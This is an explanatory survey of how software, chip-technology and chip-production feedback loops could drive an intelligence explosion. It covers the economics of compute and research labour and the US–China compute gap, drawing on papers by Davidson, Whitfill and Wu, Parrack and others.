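# How compute supply chains and industrial capacity shape who would lead an intelligence explosion

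## Three feedback loops and the countries each would favour

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI systems that improve AI. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), introduced the idea by imagining a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Using AI to build better AI, up to the point where the work needs no humans, is now called recursive self-improvement.

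Researchers disagree about how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The looser definition is the useful one for asking who would lead, because a country could fall years behind within months even if capabilities never became infinite.

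AI already does some of the work of developing AI. According to figures from the AI developer Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If this trend leads to an intelligence explosion, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argued in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which company and country leads will depend on whether the explosion relies on existing chips, better chip designs, or new factories to make more chips.

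### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Developers use it to train new models, run research experiments, and run finished models (inference). The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Chip counts are misleading because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one, so analysts convert a mixed stock into the number of chips of one type that would give the same total performance. H100-equivalents are based on Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and B300-equivalents on its much faster B300, released in 2025. A company with 10,000 chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 has 5,000 H100-equivalents. The same stock comes to far fewer B300-equivalents, so a comparison between countries has to use the same unit throughout.

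Effective compute measures computing power adjusted for improvements in software. A method that trains an equally good model with half the arithmetic doubles effective compute on the same chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, with 4.2 times as much compute and algorithms 3 times as efficient (the product is nearer thirteen, but they round). The software contribution is hard to estimate. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues find that the compute needed to predict text as accurately as the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5-fold a year. Their figure is for a single fixed level of performance that is now modest.

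### What it means to lead

The first actor to reach an AI capability, such as a model that can do all of an AI company's research, can still have less of that capability than a rival. People who talk about an AI race usually mean the race to get there first.

Quantity matters because the owner of an AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce this could create. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, assuming expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The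 number scales with hardware, so a rival with the same model and a tenth of the inference compute would have a tenth as many researchers.

A third sense of leading is having an advantage that rivals cannot undo. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rival six months behind has about a third of what the leader has. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the same rival has a tenth. But a rival who continues on the same path still reaches the leader's current level six months later, so the leader has to use that time to make the lead last.

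Chan and colleagues think a state might manage that by turning a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, though the spread of capabilities to others would work against it. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is more doubtful about the physical world. It finds very fast software gains after automation quite plausible, but considers it unsettled whether a large supply of brilliant AI workers would be enough to produce radical new technologies within a couple of years. If it takes longer, a software leader could be far ahead in capability for some time but have limited means of making that lead permanent.

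### The three loops

Good had one feedback loop in mind, but Davidson and colleagues count three. For each loop, they estimate the delay, the rough chance that it would accelerate without help from the others, and how far it could grow before reaching physical limits. They measure this growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute.

In the software loop, AI takes over the research and engineering that companies such as OpenAI do to improve training algorithms, data, refinements made after training, and techniques for getting more from a model as it runs. The main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months. Refinements after training take much less time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself and room for about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement (13 in their summary, 12 in their text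 and tables).

The estimate of twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold gain, rests on a short chain of guesses. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a companion note from Forethought, the same research organisation, starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29, an extrapolation that predates the model OpenAI released under that name in 2026. Matching human efficiency would therefore cut training compute by five orders of magnitude. The note then adds 4 to 10 more, a range taken from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

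Davidson and Houlden argue that AI could learn more efficiently than the brain, partly because brains see very little data. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses and takes in about 10^9 data points in thirty years, whereas the usual rule for language models is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If that rule also held for brains, which it may well not, a learner given more data could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute. The first step depends entirely on the assumed training run. If a model of the same ability needed only 10^26 FLOP, three of the twelve orders of magnitude would disappear.

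In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by taking over the thinking in research and development. It does this at Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan, which makes them, ASML of the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print their patterns, and similar firms. Existing chip factories, or fabs, then make better chips. A new design can go into production within weeks, but it makes little difference until a great many copies have been made. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that printing as many chips as the world already has would take around a year.

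Davidson and colleagues put the chance that this loop accelerates on its own at about 65%. Historically, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has coincided with about five doublings in computation per dollar. Cognitive work is only part of that spending, and returns will get worse as chips near their limits, but they still expect each doubling of cognitive work to more than double output.

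Forethought measures the room for improvement in operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at roughly ten erasures per operation it allows 3 × 10^19, about six orders of magnitude more. Current kinds of chip can achieve only two of those six. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might get past the limit.

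The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots take over mining and transporting the materials and building and running the fabs, and the extra chips train AI that designs better robots. This is the slowest of the three loops because a new fab takes years to build, but Davidson and colleagues consider it the most likely to accelerate on its own, with a probability of about 80%. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so output more than doubles if the robots also improve. Scarce raw materials would reduce this growth, although innovation has more than offset scarcity in the past.

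Energy sets the upper limit here. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could expand the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would increase the energy available to AI chips about 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

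All these odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. This omission matters a lot for which country leads, because those obstacles differ between countries.

### When a loop speeds up

Handing research over to AI speeds up progress. Whether progress then keeps accelerating or slows again depends on r, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. After full automation, output also becomes input, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is greater than 1, doubling the number of AI researchers leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency, so progress keeps accelerating.

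Davidson and Houlden derive how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how well research divides among many workers. Parallel workers duplicate effort and wait for each other's results, and p = 1 means nothing is lost this way. The factor is then 2^(1/r − 1). For r = 1.2, the exponent is −0.17, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. For r = 0.7, the exponent is +0.43, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last.

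These small differences in r compound with each doubling. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. With r = 1.2, the tenth takes about one month, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 27 months, which is why such models produce infinities. With r = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes more than three and a half years.

These figures also depend on p. Davidson and Houlden's own middle assumptions imply p = 0.3, which changes 0.89 to 0.97 and 1.35 to 1.09. The tipping point stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up above it and slows down below it much more gradually.

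Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that r is conventionally estimated from past progress. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, returns are strong enough for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden start with such an estimate for computer vision, r = 1.4, and adjust it five times. They double it to 2.8 because efficient training also yields more capable models, then raise it to about 4 to account for refinements after training. They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines on which easy discoveries remain, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. With adjustments this large, the estimate is not a firm basis for saying whether r is above or below 1, and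 they themselves call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

A more recent calculation comes out somewhat higher. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, though in two of them the 90% interval for r extends below 1. Averaging the underlying parameters, they find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last and that the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. Their averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of work, whereas it would less than double if researchers got in each other's way. Without this effect, the same r gives about 82% instead of 76%. They add that economists have tested equations of this type on growth of a few percent a year, far from the conditions of an explosion.

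In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls as software approaches its limits, and progress stops accelerating once r drops below 1. With compute held constant, they estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Gains of that size would matter a great deal to anyone six months behind.

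The threshold has not been crossed yet. Cunningham and colleagues use a different method to study it, one that does not assume full automation. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, they calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been around 9%, according to a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers. It has been rising.

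Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, but Ord points out that a developer has to train a model before it can help build its successor. If each round of the loop takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. The delays in the three loops therefore matter separately from r. A loop that takes months and one that takes years can both have an r above 1, but the owner of the faster one will complete many rounds while the other is still building its facilities.

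### Three types of explosion

The loops would probably start in a fixed order. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can observe their own work and generate training data from it, and because software needs no physical experiments. Chip research would come later because it depends on physical experiments and on specialists, mostly outside AI companies, who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Production would come last because it requires capable robots. Each loop continues when the next one starts, so there are three main combinations.

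A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI-designed chip improvements, but no robots. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

| Type of explosion | Slowest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room in effective compute | Countries likely to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model (months) | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude | United States |
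| AI-technology | Printing a new stock of chips (many months) | about 75% | about 18 | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Full-stack | Building fabs (years) | about 90% | about 23 with energy captured on Earth | The above, China, the Gulf states and many others |

The chances rise down the table because loops that are too weak alone may be strong enough together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, growth became infinite within six years with full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere.

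Adding a feedback loop can only speed up an intelligence explosion, but Davidson and colleagues expect explosions that need more loops to be slower. If software alone proves too weak, the explosion has to wait for chips or fabs, so it will start more gradually than one that software could have driven by itself. They sketch gradual, bumpy and rapid courses that events might take.

### From loops to countries

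Which country each type of explosion would favour depends on who owns the inputs it needs. Whoever has the most existing chips and the best algorithms would lead a software explosion. Most AI compute is in the United States and most frontier developers are American, so Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen there first. If the explosion were large enough, the front-runner could pull so far ahead that power would end up in one country or even one company.

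In an AI-technology explosion, the owners of chips and algorithms would still have direct control, but they could not keep up the pace alone, because better chip designs have to be manufactured. The supply chain for that runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Companies there would have indirect influence, and power would be less concentrated.

A full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy. Davidson and colleagues think countries like China and Saudi Arabia would have a better chance of leading here, because their strong industrial base and permissive regulation make them willing and able to expand their industry quickly. They suggest that authoritarian states in general might have an edge.

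The paper claims only that China and the Gulf states are more likely to play a large part in a full-stack explosion than in the other two types. It does not predict that China would win one, and it still lists the United States and its allies. The argument takes up a few paragraphs and a small table, with no counts of chips by country, no figures for fab capacity or electricity, and no measure of how permissive any government is. It also lists Saudi Arabia alongside China as though they had the same strengths, although China is the world's largest manufacturer and Saudi Arabia mainly has energy and capital to offer.

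Two readers commented on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) when it was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, and neither discussed which countries each loop would favour. One of them, OscarD, thought the notion of accelerating progress was underspecified. OscarD argued that automation will at first make at least one step faster than the last and that physical limits will eventually end the acceleration, so the number of steps in between matters most. OscarD would rather know when the transition starts, how long it takes, and what level effective compute has reached by the time progress slows to its 2025 pace. The comment also noted that the estimates of room for growth vary widely in quality, since the Sun's output is known almost exactly but the figures for software and chip technology are highly speculative.

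The other reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected to the paper's top speed. Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so, and point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double about that fast. Kokotajlo replied that an example from nature gives a lower bound on the maximum speed, not an upper one.

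Readers elsewhere raised two objections that bear more directly on who would lead, and the paper's side agreed with both. The first was that improvements to ASML's machines often require new fabs, which means that part of the chip technology loop takes far longer than months. If so, an AI-technology explosion would be slower than the table suggests, and the countries that supply the machines would keep their influence longer. The second was that a full-stack explosion might look less like robots building chip factories and more like AI labour enlarging the whole economy, especially energy. That is close to an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines with little human labour, and it would favour large industrial countries over those that excel in a few steps of chipmaking.

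Treating the types separately also hides how much their order matters. If a software explosion comes first and runs for several orders of magnitude, the country that hosted it enters the later stages with far better AI than anyone else, which it can use to design chips, robots and faster construction methods. China's industrial base would then be competing with a country that has a head start in everything that thinking can speed up. If software progress stalls early, no country gets this head start, and the years needed to build fabs and power stations matter from the start.

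## How more chips turn into faster AI research

A software explosion would run on existing chips, so the leader's advantage would depend on how much more research a company can do with more chips. AI companies use most of their research chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to training that wasn't directly used in a released product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

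AI workers used very little research compute until coding agents arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, however, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what AI companies spend on such inference.

While humans do the thinking, more chips let a lab test more ideas but don't help it come up with them. Once AI does the thinking, the same chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

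### Substitutes and complements

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The inputs are research compute, K, and cognitive labour, L:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, and γ sets the weight of compute relative to labour. The important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. The formula assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas form.

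If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so a lab short of chips can compensate with more or better researchers, who choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so researchers at a lab short of chips come up with ideas faster than the lab can test them, and each extra researcher adds less than the last.

The difference becomes very large when labour is abundant. The table shows how much research effort increases when a lab multiplies its labour and keeps its compute fixed, assuming equal weights on the two inputs.

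| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times the effort | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | none |

Whitfill and Wu then make the rate of algorithmic improvement proportional to F^λ. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, as p does in Davidson and Houlden's model. They conclude that a software explosion is plausible if the inputs are substitutes and implausible if they are complements.

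Complementarity makes a runaway lead less likely, but it also makes any lead depend more on chips. A country with excellent researchers and few chips could keep up reasonably well if σ were 2, but if σ were 0.5, its researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

Full automation weakens this distinction. If AI supplies all the labour, a lab with twice the chips can run twice the experiments and have twice the researchers, so F doubles regardless of σ. But σ still determines how far a rival with better software, and therefore more AI researchers per chip, can make up for having fewer chips.

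*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research that is only partly automated, as it is today. It divides research into tasks that complement each other, some of which only humans can do. More efficient AI supplies more labour per chip for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the number of tasks that need humans. A few tasks that need people can therefore still hold back a company with a huge stock of chips. The model omits experimental compute, so it can't be used to estimate how much the shortage of chips for experiments would add to the delay.

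### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on four labs: DeepMind for 2014–2024, OpenAI for 2016–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wanted to do. If a lab buys a lot more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, it is treating the two as substitutes.

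With this approach, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). But the calculation assumes that a unit of research compute was as useful in 2024 as in 2014, although frontier models grew enormously in between. Testing an idea in a small model may reveal little about whether it works in a large one. They therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its frontier models. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

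The contradiction arises because compute can be priced per unit of arithmetic or per experiment. Arithmetic became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which looks as if they were substituting compute for staff. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still shifted spending from staff to experiments, as one would expect if they couldn't do without experiments.

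We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training that year. The definitions may differ, and the size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant. If it changed, both values of σ could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

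They also reran the analysis with other samples and price measures. The near-frontier version kept giving values around or below zero. The simpler version was less stable, with σ falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies that the inputs are complements.

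Both economists later worked with Cunningham and colleagues, and the group describes the findings as inconclusive. They would like labs to randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### From a compute lead to a speed lead

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because research can't be divided perfectly among parallel workers.

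These two numbers imply an exponent:

ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Research speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of compute. The table extrapolates from Parrack's single pair of figures to other ratios. It also gives results for an exponent of 0.3, the value of p that follows from Davidson and Houlden's middle assumptions about parallel research.

| Compute ratio | Research speed, exponent 0.3 | Research speed, exponent 0.51 | Number of AI workers |
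|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3.5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 9 | 1.9 times | 3.1 times | 9 times |
| 100 | 4.0 times | 10.6 times | 100 times |

The exponent is a weak point in the argument. The averages that Chan and colleagues use would put it above 1, so a ninefold compute lead would produce more than a ninefold speed lead. A country with nine times the compute could therefore plausibly do AI research anywhere from less than twice as fast to more than nine times as fast.

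As a lab pulls ahead, it would also lose some of its speed advantage because it faces harder problems than the lab behind it. In the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so efficiency eventually grows in proportion to effort. A lab with a permanent 3.5-fold edge in research effort would then end up with algorithms 3.5 times as efficient as its rival's, a lead of about 14 months. A ninefold edge would give it a two-year lead. This calculation assumes that neither lab learns from the other and that AI hasn't yet taken over the research. Once it has, better algorithms would also enlarge the leader's AI workforce, and the gap could keep growing.

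Deployment follows a different rule. Millions of AI workers who write software, design parts or defend computer networks don't all have to solve the same research problem, so nine times the compute runs about nine times as many of them. Parrack, who puts US compute at nine times China's, argues that this would matter even if research speeds were equal. The US could assign several AI defenders to each Chinese AI attacker and still have more workers everywhere else. (National ratios like this one depend on whether analysts count chips by location, by user or by company.)

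Parrack calls the US's nine-to-one advantage in compute something of a floor. If China had 1 unit of compute and the US had 9, and each put 0.5 units into research, the US would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. But several American labs compete with each other. If four of them each used as much compute for research as China did, the US would have 7 units left and the ratio would be 14 to 1.

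Counting workers this way assumes that the two countries' models are equally good and need the same amount of compute to run. If a Chinese model did the same work with a third of the compute, a ninefold lead in chips would become a threefold lead in workers. The value of the work may also grow more slowly than the number of workers, especially where they have to wait for factories, laboratories or people.

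### If China pools its chips

National compute totals overstate the advantage of any one company. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool the chips of several companies in a government project while the US could not, leaving American companies to run separate experiments and keep the results to themselves.

How much pooling would help depends on how concentrated the chips already are. If US compute is nine times China's, an American company with more than a ninth of the US total has more compute than all of China. A company with a quarter of the US total would have 2.25 times as much compute as China's pooled stock and, using Parrack's exponent, would do research about 1.5 times as fast.

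The US lead looks less secure if we start from Parrack's ratio between labs, in which the American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as the Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab holds 20% of China's compute, the American lab has only 70% as much as a project that pools all of China's compute, and the pooled project would do research about 1.2 times as fast. If the Chinese lab holds 40%, the American lab would do research about 1.2 times as fast as the pooled project. The two would be equally fast if the Chinese lab held 29%.

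These calculations probably overstate how much a pooled project would gain. They treat all chips as available for research, although companies need many of them to serve customers. They also ignore how hard it is to make different types of chip in different data centres work together. On the other hand, they leave out the research that competing American labs duplicate, which pooling would reduce. With an exponent near 0.5, four equal companies would each work at about half the speed of a single company with all their chips.

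Pooling matters much less for deployment. American companies' AI workers all contribute to the economy whether or not the companies share secrets, so the US would keep most of its advantage in the number of AI workers even if one Chinese project matched the best American lab in research.

### Do better algorithms make chips less important?

Evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) seems to count against the whole argument from compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Roughly 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in three months at 40% of peak speed.

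According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models could have used more, given the word "most". Even so, a lab that knew Anthropic's methods could apparently train a very strong model with a modest number of chips, which makes it harder to keep a lead through the cost of training alone.

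Chips still matter for finding the methods. If experiments take most of a lab's research compute, a final run that uses little compute can depend on many trials that used a lot, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In remarks covered by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms. A country with many chips would then have an advantage in discovery, but would keep it only as long as its discoveries stayed secret.

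Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. In the example, it improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale is only a small obstacle to a software explosion, given how companies probably measure their progress. It could matter more to a rival with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold, so the same published ideas would help the owner of a large cluster far more than the owner of a small one.

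Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where the gains came from by training small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then comparing the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of new designs was to make much larger training runs workable. Automated researchers could speed up data work in particular by training models on different datasets to see which work best, though each trial needs chips.

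OpenAI's pretraining loss recently began falling faster, which might be an early sign of such a speed-up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in that record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

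In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so in early 2026 it could apply two years of human research at once and use compute it had not yet put into larger runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the record shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that account. Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test data.

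Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Broader capability indexes don't show the 2026 break at all, according to a METR note described in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much faster AI research has become, but it does suggest that a company with spare chips and a backlog of ideas can make a lot of progress in a few months.

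### How much of the research AI already does

Surveys suggest that AI makes its users more productive, but the results are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey estimated their productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times, while users of Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic estimated theirs at about 4 times. AI models generally beat humans who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

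METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

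Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still active in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) questions whether automation caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and may be the same gain from reinforcement learning. If so, we can learn little about automation from the acceleration.

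In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's conclusion as given and estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, it grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

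This calculation assumes a value of σ that Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish, but it allows a rough check on their results. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort while compute stayed on its previous path, so a twofold to threefold acceleration in algorithms would be very hard to achieve. If AI labour did cause the doubling at Anthropic, chips for experiments were not yet as tight a constraint as the near-frontier estimate suggests.

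A shortage of chips for experiments could become a bottleneck later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce spurts of growth that end when a harder part of the work becomes the limit. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model. If AI cuts the compute for one of them a hundredfold and leaves the other unchanged, the total falls only by about half. When the remaining gains require large experiments, a lab without enough chips to test its AI researchers' ideas would lose ground to one with chips to spare.

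## Who holds the chips, and why the gap between models is smaller

Leading American AI developers have about ten times as much compute as leading Chinese ones. In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a report for the US think tank Institute for Progress, Pilz and Khan (2026) estimate that at the end of 2026 the top five US developers average about 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, and the top five Chinese developers about 130,000. Their 80% interval for the ratio is 6 to 18.

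Parrack's estimate for a leading lab on each side was only 3.5 to 1. With Parrack's exponent, a ratio of 10 would make the American lab's research about 3.2 times as fast, instead of 1.9 times. The higher ratio also weakens the worry that China could catch up by pooling its chips. The top five Chinese developers together have about 650,000 B300-equivalents, less than half as many as the average top-five American developer. At the low end of the interval, 6 to 1, the average American developer would still have 1.2 times as much compute as all five Chinese developers combined, though a government project could also use chips that belong to other Chinese companies and the state.

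### What the ratio counts

The compute gap is larger or smaller depending on what analysts count.

| What is counted | US-to-China ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips located in each country, end of 2026 | about 11 | Pilz and Khan |
| Chips by the home country of the user, end of 2026 | about 8 | Pilz and Khan |
| Average compute of the top five developers, end of 2026 | about 10 | Pilz and Khan |
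| Memory bandwidth of the top developers, end of 2026 | about 6 | Pilz and Khan |
| Compute that has arrived in each country since 2022 | about 7 | Epoch AI |

Location matters most if a government might seize data centres on its soil or cut off foreign customers. It is a poor guide to who uses the chips, though. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Chinese companies can legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, and counting by user adds those chips to China's total. Suppose the US has 11 units of compute at home and China has 1. If American users still have 11 units, Chinese users need about 1.4 to bring the ratio down to 8, so more than a quarter of their compute would have to come from abroad. The share would be higher if American companies also used chips in other countries.

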